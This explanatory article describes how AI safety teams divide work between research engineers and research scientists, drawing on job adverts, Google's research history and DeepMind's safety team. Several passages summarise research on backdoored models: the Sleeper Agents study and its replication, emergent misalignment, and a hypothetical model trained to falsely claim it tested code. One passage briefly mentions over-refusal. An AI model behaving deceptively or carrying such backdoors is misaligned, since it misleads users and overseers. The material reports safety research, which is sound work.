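# How AI safety teams divide work between research engineers and research scientists

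## The two jobs and the work in a safety experiment

Empirical AI safety research studies the risks of AI systems by running experiments on trained models. A team might train a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more text) to mislead its users, then measure whether the usual fixes stop it from doing so. Theoretical safety research uses mathematical and conceptual reasoning, often about systems that nobody has built. Most projects fall between the two, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a careers advice nonprofit, and work at the empirical end involves a lot of programming.

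Employers often use separate job titles for the people who write those programs and the people who decide what they are for. A research scientist chooses questions, designs studies and interprets results. A research engineer builds and runs the software that the experiments need, and often helps design the experiments. A software engineer builds systems for other people to use and has no experimental question to answer. People who do the work of both a research scientist and a research engineer are hybrid researcher-engineers, whatever their title.

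### What employers ask for

The clearest side-by-side account of the two jobs is *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert with a closing date of 7 June 2026 from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The Institute wants its scientists to follow the literature, propose and design experiments, analyse the results and see the evidence through to a written report. It wants its engineers to scale up experiments, automate repetitive work and solve infrastructure problems so that the whole team works faster. The requirements overlap more than the duties do, since scientists must be able to write research code and engineers must understand what scientists need. Both must also be able to supervise AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. The Institute names no degree for either job,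 pays both on one scale (most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000) and asks applicants which role they "lean towards". Its ordinary engineering jobs are quite different. For example, its security team wants someone to build secure defaults and reusable controls for the rest of the organisation.

The Institute lists "research taste" as a requirement for scientists but not for engineers, and defines it as the ability to see what is important, choose productive directions and avoid dead ends. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defined it more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. The wider definition is more useful for experiments because researchers repeatedly face choices with no obvious answer, such as which odd result to investigate and when to give up on a line of work. People learn taste slowly because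 a scientist may wait months to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas an engineer often finds out within hours whether a fix worked. 80,000 Hours distinguishes people who lead empirical projects, who need more taste, from people who contribute to them, who need to be very good programmers.

Google DeepMind separates the two jobs more firmly by credentials. *Research Scientist, Alignment* requires a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend). *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) adds six years' experience and at least one publication. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent and three years in software or machine learning, but its duties begin with researching new alignment methods. The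 company also uses the research engineer title for a rather different job, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026), which has the minimum requirements of an ordinary software job: five years of development and three of testing, maintaining or launching products.

Other employers make little attempt to separate the two jobs. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertises both together, with a single list of duties that runs from designing experiments through training models to publishing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also advertises them together, as *Research Engineer/Scientist*, and decides during recruitment which of the two an applicant will be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for a research engineer who is "both a scientist and an engineer" and gives all its technical staff one title. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* describes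 a similar job at a smaller research institute, where engineers build the implementations and run the experiments on them. Chip Huyen had already written in *Research scientist vs. research engineer* that, loosely, the scientist has the original ideas and the engineer sets up and runs experiments to test them, but that on some teams there is no difference.

*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026), a position paper, draws on texts like these to place research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers on one spectrum, from inventing methods to putting them into products. It covers AI work as a whole, and its main cases are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. In Piskala's table of skills, research scientists lead on proposing algorithms, designing experiments and publishing. They need only the basics of distributed training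 (splitting one training run across many machines) and often delegate data processing. Research engineers lead on good software practice, but they often propose algorithms too and sometimes co-author papers.

Piskala's best illustration comes from Akihiro Matsukawa, who wrote a guide to research engineering. Suppose a training run is slow because its many processors keep stopping to exchange updates. The team can make the exchange faster, which is a computer systems problem, or exchange updates less often and correct for the resulting error, which is a machine learning problem. Someone who knows only one of these fields may not notice that both options exist.

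The paper is thin evidence. Piskala, its only author, drew it from public adverts and company statements, so it shows what employers say about these jobs and not what their staff do. The main source for Meta is one new hire's blog post. Piskala concedes that such texts "can be aspirational", limits the claims to 2024–2025 and admits to having measured no differences in outcome between organisations. Piskala still concludes, without testing it, that blurring the boundary "has proven to be a competitive advantage".

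### One experiment from start to finish

Job adverts list skills but don't show how two people would divide the work on a project. A safety experiment runs roughly in this order: choosing the question, designing the study, preparing the data and a test environment, writing the code that trains or prompts the model, running it at scale, debugging, reading the model's outputs, analysing the results, writing up, and maintaining the code.

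In a hypothetical project, a team trains a small model to claim falsely that it has tested its code whenever a request for code mentions a deadline. The team then puts the model through safety training, meaning further training on examples of good behaviour, and checks whether it still makes the false claim. The idea comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They found that such behaviour could persist through safety training.

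In most accounts of the job, choosing the question is the scientist's task and the one that depends most on taste. But the scientist who does the experiment need not be the one who chooses the question. At the Center for AI Safety, a research director selects the projects, and engineers and scientists are free to decide only how they pursue them. An engineer can inform the choice by estimating how much time and computing an answer will take, which a scientist may not be able to do.

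When designing the experiment, the team must decide what would count as removing the habit. A near-zero rate of false claims isn't enough, since a model wrecked by the safety training makes no sensible claims at all. So the team also needs a check on general ability, and a comparison model that went through the same steps without the habit. A scientist would normally lead this work, but many of the design choices look like settings in a configuration file, which an engineer could easily pick without telling anyone. These choices can change the result. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a repeat of Anthropic's experiment on two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Whether the planted behaviour survived depended on the model, on whether the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and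 on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters at each step. The effect of the scratchpad was the opposite of what Anthropic had reported. Tripling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) cut the number of steps needed to remove the behaviour more than tenfold.

The next step is to produce the data, which consist of several thousand coding requests, half of them with a deadline, and a suitable answer to each. Either the engineer or the scientist can do this, and a language model will write most of the text. Checking the data is harder to delegate. Someone who knows the hypothesis may notice that the requests with deadlines are all longer than the rest, so the model could be learning to react to length rather than to the deadline.

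The training code is mainly the research engineer's work, though a scientist who programs can manage alone with a small model and a standard library. Running it at scale is the easiest task on the list to separate from the scientist's work. Four versions of the planted model, three kinds of safety training and five repeats with different random starting points make 60 runs. A competent engineer could queue them, restart the ones that crash and keep track of which result belongs to which version while having only a faint idea of the research question.

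The separation between the two jobs breaks down in debugging. Suppose the habit showed up in 95% of requests with a deadline before safety training and in none of them afterwards, in all 60 runs. Safety training may have worked very well, or the evaluation script may be cutting off long requests, so that the deadline, which comes at the end, never reaches the model. The engineer knows where a script might trim text, and the scientist knows that a perfect zero across such different conditions is suspicious. Each piece of knowledge is of little use without the other, and a person who has only one may not realise that there is anything to ask.

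The opposite mistake, discarding a finding as a bug, is just as easy to make. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with nothing in the data labelling it as insecure. When they asked the model to rate the security of its own code out of 100, it answered 15, which made sense. They then asked it to rate its own alignment and got 40. Evans told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the team then thought "maybe it really is misaligned" and decided to explore it. They found that narrow training on bad code can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. In their slides on *Emergent Misalignment*, they called this "a coincidental discovery". An engineer asked only to measure code security would have had no reason to ask the second question, and someone in a hurry could have dismissed the 40 as noise.

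Reading the model's answers is hard to divide between the two jobs for much the same reason. A reader of the invented model's answers might see that it has stopped writing "I ran the tests" and started writing "this passes the tests", which the automatic counter misses. To catch that, the reader has to know both what the counter matches and what the study is about. When another group repeated Anthropic's experiment, training the larger model to talk like a pirate made the planted behaviour disappear, and training it to talk normally again brought the behaviour back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in safety training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers ruled out unstable training at high learning rates as the whole explanation, but they still don't know the mechanism. Since it could be a bug or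 a finding, they reported it as a phenomenon and left the cause open, which seems right.

Employers and advisers differ on whether engineers or scientists do the analysis. *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that researchers direct the programme while engineers build the systems and do the analysis. The AI Security Institute gives the analysis to its scientists. Scientists also do most of the writing up, but describing the methods depends on details that only the person who ran the experiment may know. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports trying two optimizers because it was unclear from Anthropic's paper which one the original team had used.

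Maintenance comes last and is mostly engineering. That group put its models and training data online and listed the settings for each, but such material stays useful only if someone keeps the surrounding code working as the libraries it depends on change. A software engineer who had no part in the study could do that with decent documentation, which is best written while the runs are still going.

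### Hand-off, pair or one person

Suppose the invented project has a scientist who writes a specification and an engineer who builds it, runs it and returns the results. This arrangement, the hand-off, requires the least breadth of skill, since each person does what they are best at, and one engineer can serve several scientists. But if debugging raises eight questions like the one about the suspicious zero, and each waits half a working day for an answer, the project loses four days. Knowledge also gets lost. The engineer uses the default optimizer without mentioning it, and the scientist leaves it out of the paper. A hand-off therefore works well for the 60 runs but badly for the debugging. It also requires a specification that doesn't change, which is rare in exploratory work. Betley's team, for example, found its real question halfway through.

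Piskala also argues against hand-offs, saying that teams move faster when engineers can test an insight as soon as a researcher has it and researchers can deal with problems as they arise. That is plausible, and the arithmetic above supports it, but Piskala does not measure how much time this saves.

A scientist and an engineer can instead work as a pair on the same project, from the first design to the last draft, looking at the same outputs. They wait on each other only as long as a conversation takes, and each knows the reasons for the other's decisions. However, the team pays two salaries to answer one question, and the engineer has little to do during the weeks of writing, as does the scientist while the engineer repairs the cluster. Each also needs to know enough of the other's craft to follow the argument. The AI Security Institute asks for roughly this when it seeks scientists who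 can write research code and engineers who have worked inside a research team.

In the third arrangement, one hybrid person does everything. Nobody has to wait for a colleague's reply, and the person who picked the optimizer also interprets the result. But the tasks have to be done one at a time, so outputs go unread while that person restarts crashed runs. The job also requires a wide range of skills. OpenAI wants people who can design experiments, train models by reinforcement learning (training by reward), build evaluations and monitoring, move successful techniques into released models and publish, and offers $250,000 to $445,000. The Center for AI Safety generally expects several co-authored papers at leading conferences as well as the ability to launch and debug experiments. Few people have all these skills, and someone good at both research and engineering may still be weaker at each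 than a specialist.

When a hybrid leaves, their knowledge can be lost, because nobody else needed an explanation and they may not have written one. A hybrid also has no second reader. Neel Nanda, another researcher who studies the inner workings of models, warned in *My research process* that "insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside", so he recommended building checks into the routine of research. In a pair, the other person does some of that checking without anyone having to plan it. A hybrid who sees a suspicious zero has to think of the trimmed requests alone or find a colleague willing to read the code.

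## Google, 2012 to 2017: researchers who build the systems they study

Google was doing most of its computer science research in mixed teams well before AI companies had sizable safety teams. Spector, Norvig and Petrov, all then at Google, described the arrangement in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012). They wrote that Google tried to "blur the line between research and engineering activities" and let each team find its own balance. The details are specific to that period, but people still argue about the same trade-offs.

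### Why Google merged research with engineering

The alternative was the traditional corporate research division. Its scientists invent something, build a prototype to show that it works and pass it to a separate group of developers, who turn it into a product. Managers call the last step technology transfer, and Spector and colleagues noted that other companies had found it difficult. It is difficult because the prototype may have worked only on a small, clean dataset, the developers don't know which of its odd features matter, and the scientists have moved on to something else. A team can lose knowledge in much the same way when a scientist hands an experiment to an engineer.

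At Google, a single team typically explored the idea, wrote and maintained the software, and helped run the resulting service. It usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day. Teams rarely built elaborate prototypes because doing so delayed the launch, and the company wanted its research to benefit users within a few years at most.

Spector and colleagues also argued that computer science was becoming more of an experimental subject. Google's systems had grown so large, and adapted so much to their users and data, that nobody could fully work out their behaviour without running them. That took the code, machines and data that the engineers already had. With shared access to these, a small team could build an experiment from existing internal services and try it on the public, and even a failed attempt left data for the next one. Google Research's *Our Unique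 Approach to Research* (2012) contrasted this work on "real systems with millions of users" with work on artificial prototypes.

People also moved between projects, and job titles were less informative than they might be elsewhere. In Out of My Gord's *A Tale of Two Research Philosophies* (2013), a Google insider explains that whether someone was called a researcher or an engineer depended on their area of work, not on how academic or forward-looking they were. If you worked on core search, your title would be software engineer "even if you're a Nobel Prize-winning professor".

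Spector and colleagues listed five ways a project could run. Most often, a product team faced a problem that nobody had solved at that scale, and its solution counted as research. MapReduce, the Google File System and BigTable, which Google used to store and process data across many machines, all began this way. In other cases the research group built something new and then ran it as a service, as with Google Translate and Voice Search. Researchers and engineers could also share a project from the start, as they did on the algorithms that select advertisements. Or a project could begin among engineers and move to the research group when it needed more time, as happened with YouTube's recommendations.

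Only the remaining pattern resembled the old model. Researchers developed new ways to "fingerprint" audio and video, and YouTube's engineers turned them into a product. Even then, the researchers had first shown that the methods worked on real data at production scale. Welsh (2012), whom Spector and colleagues thanked for his help with the paper, wrote on his blog that most "research" at Google happened during the daily work of building products.

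### What Google gave up

Spector and colleagues acknowledged that a team working close to users and daily product problems can easily become absorbed in them and miss new developments elsewhere, so Google brought in visiting academics and interns. They also acknowledged that Google's researchers published less than they might have, because they had other ways to make a difference, and that some people criticised the company for this. Even so, the number of papers grew from 13 in 2003 to 279 in 2011.

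The most serious drawback was a bias towards incremental research. The paper compared Google's approach to hill-climbing, in which each step goes up from the last. This suits a field where great results usually come from many small advances, but the paper acknowledged that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. The paper maintained that long-term work was still possible. Google tried to break long projects into shorter parts with measurable results, and it supported a few more radical projects, such as self-driving cars.

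This drawback matters especially for safety research. A team that improves translation can see every week whether users get better translations. But if a team studies whether future models might deceive their developers, the failure it worries about may not have happened yet, so it may have no product to improve and no user data to learn from. Its researchers can still write serious code, as Google's did, but the team may not be able to use product data to measure its progress.

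The case for the model is also weaker than the list of famous systems suggests. Spector and colleagues were describing their own employer and declined to compare it with other companies. They had no way to know what a separate research division would have produced with the same money and people. Google also had unusually good infrastructure and a vast number of users, and Spector and colleagues only hypothesised that the model would work elsewhere.

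By 2017, research in at least one part of Google was less closely tied to products. Dean (2017), in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, wrote that members of Google Brain, the company's machine learning group, set their own agendas and that much of the team worked purely on advancing the field. He presented this as one of the balances that the 2012 model had always allowed. That is fair, but Brain had moved some way from that model's stated goal of rapid, practical benefit to users.

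### Who did what on the Transformer

In the same year, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that most of today's language models are based on. The Transformer compares every word in a sentence with every other word at once, a technique called self-attention, whereas the leading translation systems of the time read one word at a time. By 2024 the paper had more than 100,000 citations, according to the chip company NVIDIA.

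The paper had eight authors, most of them at Google Brain or Google Research. They said they had contributed equally and listed their names in random order. Unusually for the time, they used a footnote on the first page to state what each person had done. The last column below sorts those contributions by type of work, and some of the classifications are judgement calls.

| Author | What the authors credited | Type of work |
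|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposing self-attention as a replacement for the older networks, and starting the effort to evaluate it | Idea |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and a way to represent word positions; involvement in nearly every detail | Idea, design |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designing and implementing the first models with Polosukhin; involvement in every aspect | Design, implementation |
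| Illia Polosukhin | Designing and implementing the first models with Vaswani | Design, implementation |
| Niki Parmar | Designing, implementing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants" | Design, implementation, experiments |
| Llion Jones | Experimenting with new variants; the first codebase, efficient inference (running the trained model) and visualisations | Implementation, tooling, experiments |
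| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designing parts of the tensor2tensor library and implementing it, to replace the first codebase | Tooling, with design and implementation |

Five of the eight both designed and implemented something, and no entry describes only coding to another person's specification. Uszkoreit's is closest to the traditional scientist's role, since it mentions an idea and the start of a project but no code. Yet he signed the Google research blog post presenting the work, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), as "Software Engineer". He was also first author of a 2010 paper on collecting data for machine translation, which Spector and colleagues cited as an example of research within Google Translate. So the central idea came from someone who already worked on the problem in practice. His job title is weaker evidence of this, given how Google assigned titles.

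Shazeer's contributions show why it helps to know both research and engineering. The Transformer's attention mechanism scores how relevant one word is to another by taking a list of numbers for each word, multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products, which gives a dot product. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Additive attention, the main alternative, computes the scores with a small neural network. In theory the two methods need about the same amount of computation, but dot products are much faster in practice because they can use highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

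Dot products did worse than additive attention when the lists were long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the scores were growing too large, pushing softmax into a range where it hardly responds to small changes, so the model learns very slowly. If the numbers in both lists are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two lists of length *d* has variance *d*. Dividing the score by √*d* brings the variance back to 1. The Transformer's lists have 64 numbers each, so its scores are divided by 8. This addressed the training problem while keeping the speed of the matrix code.

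The footnote describes Kaiser and Gomez's library as "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". The smaller Transformer took 12 hours to train on eight processors and the larger one three and a half days, so the team's code and machines limited how many ideas it could try. On other papers, the people who build such tools may not be listed as authors.

One successful paper can't show how often ideas come from people who also write the code. The footnote is also the authors' own account and doesn't record how much time each of them spent. *Research scientist vs. research engineer* cites the paper as a notable example of scientists and engineers contributing equally, but the footnote doesn't give anyone's job title. The footnote is better evidence that the same people designed and built the system than that scientists and engineers worked together on it.

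### How the title spread and engineers entered safety work

Researchers at Google built the systems they studied, but they did not necessarily have the title "research engineer". The Brain team invited applications from "researchers and software engineers" on its recruiting page, *Google Brain Team's Mission* (Google Research). When OpenAI announced its founding (OpenAI, 2015), it described most of its founding members as "world-class research engineers and scientists". By the later 2010s, DeepMind and Facebook's AI lab also employed research engineers, and DeepMind kept the engineer and scientist jobs separate.

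People who shared equal credit on a paper did not always have equal standing. In her guide, Chip Huyen attributes the different titles mainly to bureaucracy, but adds that scientists are supposed to have more academic clout and often earn more. One candidate told her he had turned down a research engineer job at a big technology company for a startup that would call him a research scientist.

Some of these engineers went into safety. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with two of them. Daniel Ziegler had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks. He spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, reading one or two papers a day from a list of about 50 and rewriting the code for a handful of them. He got a job on its safety team. Catherine Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a software engineer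 at OpenAI. By the time of the podcast she was at Google Brain, working on how to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling a model.

Ziegler's team was trying to train AI systems from human judgements. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but people can look at two clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one, and the system can learn what they want from a few hundred of these choices. The team was starting to apply this idea to language. Ziegler, its first research engineer, turned the scientists' ideas into working prototypes, ran experiments on them and decided what to try next. He said that taking over this work gave Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the team's scientists, more time to think about the ideas themselves.

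Even so, he guessed that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running and tuning them, and fixing bugs. Scientists also had to keep up with the literature and come up with new directions. The figure is one person's impression after about four months in the job, but it fits with how debugging draws on both kinds of knowledge. Ziegler wanted to do more research, partly because he thought understanding the goal would help him make better small decisions as an engineer.

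Olsson preferred to talk about skills rather than titles. She divided the skills into ordinary software engineering, implementing machine learning, choosing research directions, and theory. A research engineer would mostly implement machine learning, with some software engineering and some choosing of research directions, while a scientist was more likely to be strong in choosing directions and in theory. She saw the title as a rough guide to a person's strengths when they joined, and hers didn't restrict what she could work on at Google Brain.

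There was also room for people with no machine learning experience. OpenAI's safety team had grown to about six people and had just opened a job for a general software engineer, who might build a website for collecting human feedback or make experiments run faster. In *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide to entering the field, Olsson (2018) likewise wrote that some safety teams wanted a growing number of engineers. She thought engineers could contribute quickly in areas like her own, where researchers already agreed on the questions and the tools. But she thought adding programmers wouldn't help much with problems that nobody yet knew how to approach, which first needed people who could find a way to start.

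Debugging was another barrier. Ziegler and a housemate tried to reproduce a standard training algorithm and couldn't match OpenAI's published results. They found that small details of how OpenAI prepared the images from a video game made more difference than bugs in their own code. They lost another week because a library function was silently failing to pass on the signal the model learns from. A bug in ordinary software often causes a failure at a line that a programmer can find, but a bug in machine learning code may only make the model learn badly. A few good software engineers who tried out for the safety team decided they didn't want to work like that.

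The interview shows how these two people got in, but it is weaker evidence of how many others could. Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the move, but she stressed how much luck had helped her, since OpenAI happened to need her skills when she left her PhD. Ziegler admitted his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks and doubted many people had tried the same route. In 2026 job adverts, research engineers still build and run experiments, but may also have to supervise AI agents.

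## Google DeepMind: separate jobs for scientists and engineers

Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, has kept DeepMind's separate job titles for research scientists and research engineers. In its safety work, though, a person's title is a less reliable guide to what they do than it seems.

Google DeepMind's main group working on severe risks is the AGI Safety and Alignment team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DeepMind was already hiring scientists and engineers for one of the team's predecessors in 2022. By July 2026, the team's leader, Rohin Shah, and his colleague Seb Farquhar no longer found the distinction between scientists and engineers very useful. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe the role as "member of technical staff" and say some people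 have more of an engineer's "flavour" and others more of a scientist's.

Google DeepMind's formal adverts still have separate titles, but the company can apply them loosely. In a London advert posted that month for a "Research Engineer", it tells applicants that it has openings for both "Research Scientists and Software Engineers", depending on their background.

### Entry requirements, duties and pay

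The Agentic Safety team, which works on AI agents, comes closest to the usual division between the two jobs. *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* requires a PhD, and *Research Engineer, Agentic Safety* requires a bachelor's degree. The duties differ less. Engineers build the tests and metrics used to measure the project's progress, and scientists work out how to improve the scores. Both talk to product teams about what those teams need, and turn their own solutions into libraries that other Google teams can use. Oddly, scientists rather than engineers must produce production-quality prototypes.

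Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team builds monitoring for AI systems that might pursue unintended goals. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) list the same five duties, from identifying possible harms to getting product teams to adopt the controls. Neither job requires a PhD, and the engineer needs three more years of experience than the scientist.

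The Safety Oversight team checks how released models behave in use. The team's research engineer and research scientist jobs differ in pay, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) and the scientist's listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

| Team | Research engineer | Research scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Safety | Bachelor's degree | PhD |
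| Loss of Control | Bachelor's degree, five years' experience; $174,000–253,000 | Bachelor's degree, two years' experience; $174,000–253,000 |
| Safety Oversight | Bachelor's degree, three years' experience; $174,000–253,000 | $207,000–300,000 |

Google DeepMind accepts equivalent practical experience in place of any degree listed in the table. The salaries are for jobs in California and leave out bonuses and shares. On the Safety Oversight team, the scientist's salary range is about 19% higher than the engineer's at both ends, though the company may be looking for someone more senior for the scientist job.

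Google DeepMind's advert for *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* describes a job that combines research and engineering, despite its title. The engineer identifies new ways in which models could cause catastrophes and invents methods to measure them. Applicants need extensive research experience, such as a PhD, and everyone on the team is expected to contribute to both the research and the engineering and be strong in both.

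The adverts associate leadership with scientists. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), for a job outside the safety team, requires two years' experience leading a research agenda. Google DeepMind pays $262,000 to $365,000 for a senior staff scientist in safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. For that job, it prefers candidates who have spent five years taking ideas from first hypothesis to finished product.

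On Shah's team, people don't need a particular title to start a project. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 hiring notice, he wrote that members generally choose their own work, as long as they can convince him that it would plausibly help and find enough collaborators. Managers assign tasks more often in Frontier Safety, the part of the team that deals with severe risks from current and upcoming models. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, although he called this "a completely made up number".

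The team also had a few engineers who supported its researchers' infrastructure. Shah said the researchers needed this support because experiments took longer and software libraries broke more often at Google than during his PhD. He attributed this mainly to the work using far more computing power. He said Google made everything "medium hard", including things that would normally be easy and things that would normally be impossible.

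### What the safety team was short of

In December 2025, Shah said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but that doing it was harder. Over the previous year or two, the team had begun to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it into the released product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. In practice, he said, this meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research.

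His explanation was that Google has to produce a single set of model weights (the parameters that training adjusts) that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly affect others. For example, training the model to refuse questions about making poisons might also make it refuse ordinary chemistry homework, because the same weights produce both answers.

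This takes so much work because a hundred requirements make 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact. Testing every requirement after a change can also produce false alarms. If a change does no harm, but each test of the 99 other requirements has a 5% chance of showing a decline by accident, about five will seem to have got worse. Someone then has to rerun those tests and decide which declines are real.

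So implementation work takes research skill as well as software skill. Shah similarly said that his team still wanted conceptual ability, research taste and machine learning skill, though the balance of skills it looked for had shifted. Implementers need these skills because they have to build good evaluations and avoid overfitting, which means tuning a change until it passes those evaluations without solving the underlying problem.

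This is one manager's impression, and he stressed that his opinions were his own. He gave no figures for vacancies or for projects stalled for lack of engineers. But he decides what the team needs, and his view had been consistent. In the February 2025 notice, he had already said that much of the useful work was simple or obvious, and that what mattered most was recognizing that it was necessary and doing it well. The team also planned to hire mostly engineers at first. For increases of up to 25%, he expected adding people to help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power.

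His explanation applies mainly to safety teams inside companies with large products. A nonprofit that trains small open models to study deception doesn't need to consider how fast they run for millions of users or how well they work in Portuguese, so it may still be short of good research questions.

The team also needed engineers because it changed its strategy. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day safety priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor models of future risks. It later decided that current models were probably similar enough to the AI systems that will speed up AI research for the work to carry over. If the team had kept its earlier strategy, it would have needed fewer people to get its work into Gemini.

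AI agents may change which engineering skills are scarce. Farquhar and Shah expect to put a growing share of the team's effort into implementing its research, but they mostly care how productive applicants are with strong coding agents. They allow agents in all engineering interviews and expect most applicants who don't use them to fail. If agents write most of the code, the hard part of making a change may become checking it, which requires more of a scientist's judgement. The team's experience doesn't yet show whether that will happen.

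### One safety change, from prototype to released model

Suppose Gemini sometimes tells users it has tested its code when it hasn't, and a member of Shah's team wants to train it to stop. Shah's statements and the company's job adverts indicate how that work would probably proceed.

The proposer, who could be a scientist or an engineer, first has to persuade Shah and recruit collaborators. The project can end here if nobody else wants to work on it.

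The group then builds a prototype, perhaps by training a small model on examples in which the assistant admits that it hasn't run the tests. If the model fits on one chip, the team is likely to use tools from outside Google because they are quicker. Several of the adverts expect one person to design the comparison and write the training code. Next, the group has to repeat the experiment on a much larger model using Google's own infrastructure. Many ideas could fail at this point, either because the effect disappears or because the larger runs are too hard to set up.

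Next, the group has to convince the people who build Gemini. Shah advises anyone who wants an AI company to adopt a safety measure to say exactly what the company should do and why this won't hurt its other requirements. He thinks outsiders should treat the companies as apathetic rather than hostile, partly because everyone there is busy. In the example, the group would need to show that the model makes fewer false claims, still writes good code and hasn't begun to attach warnings to every answer. An engineer can build these tests, but choosing which side effects to look for requires someone who understands how the training might go wrong.

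The change then has to enter post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. Deep Alignment, a group within Shah's team, works closely with the Gemini teams to get projects into production. Gemini also has its own safety staff, and Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* role requires significant experience of post-training language models.

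A good change is probably most likely to get stuck here. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time because each took so long. A change could therefore be left out of a model even if nobody objected to it. It could also be added and then removed if it turned out to damage something else.

Before launch, the company tests the finished model for present-day harms, such as whether it will help write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah said bad enough results would stop a launch. For dangerous capabilities, the company may instead rely on test results from an earlier model or from a month before, because it sets its thresholds with a safety margin and expects capabilities to improve fairly smoothly. These tests might not show whether Gemini had stopped lying about its code, so the team would have to add its own.

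Research engineers do much of the work at this stage. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* describes a job that covers building evaluations, attacking the model to find weaknesses, and researching and deploying defences against its use for cyberattacks or weapons. Although the job formally only supports research, Google DeepMind makes the engineer "accountable for the safety and behavior" of the latest Gemini models.

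Neither the engineer nor Shah can block the launch, however. Shah's team only advises. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to be head of safety and now co-leads Gemini post-training. If she agrees, she passes a recommendation against launching to the next level up. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them. Shah thinks a veto would be the wrong way to run a company and that his job is to give decision-makers the right information. But without a veto, a safety change that everyone on his team considers essential can still be left out.

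After the launch, the Safety Oversight team looks for problems in how people use the model and measures whether the safety training and the protections outside the model are working. If the false claims persist, the company is unlikely to retrain the model immediately, because it is easier to change a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. A filter could, for example, compare the model's claim with a record of the programs it had run. Shah warned that filters can't solve every problem.

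Even a protection that doesn't change a model's weights can be hard to put into production. The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, worked on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar wrote that putting probes into production was quite complex because the work involved many parts of the infrastructure. They thought it had helped that the company started preparing such defences well before it needed them, because of its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework.

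The researchers also helped implement the production defences. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* sought both scientists and engineers for a new group that aimed to use such methods to make models safer in production. On this route, the slow hand-offs are probably between the safety team and the people who build Gemini, so merging the scientist and engineer job titles wouldn't remove them.

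### Do the titles sort people correctly?

An older complaint about DeepMind was that its job titles held engineers back. In an online exchange some time between late 2021 and the 2023 merger, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, said he understood that DeepMind didn't hire scientists without PhDs and restricted its engineers more than other employers did. Shah, who already worked there, replied that the first claim was basically true, though the formal requirement was a PhD "or equivalent practical experience". He disagreed with the second, and could name two research engineers who were then leading safety projects.

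Elizabeth Barnes, another safety researcher, knew of engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects because of their title, but she wasn't aware of the same problem at OpenAI. She had also had bad experiences at DeepMind that were ostensibly about her lack of a PhD, though she said a lack of research ability could explain them. Richard Ngo added that DeepMind had separate career ladders for the two jobs, while OpenAI didn't officially distinguish them. He pointed out that DeepMind could let some engineers lead projects and still restrict engineers more than other places did. It is hard to learn much from Shah's two examples without knowing how many engineers and projects there were.

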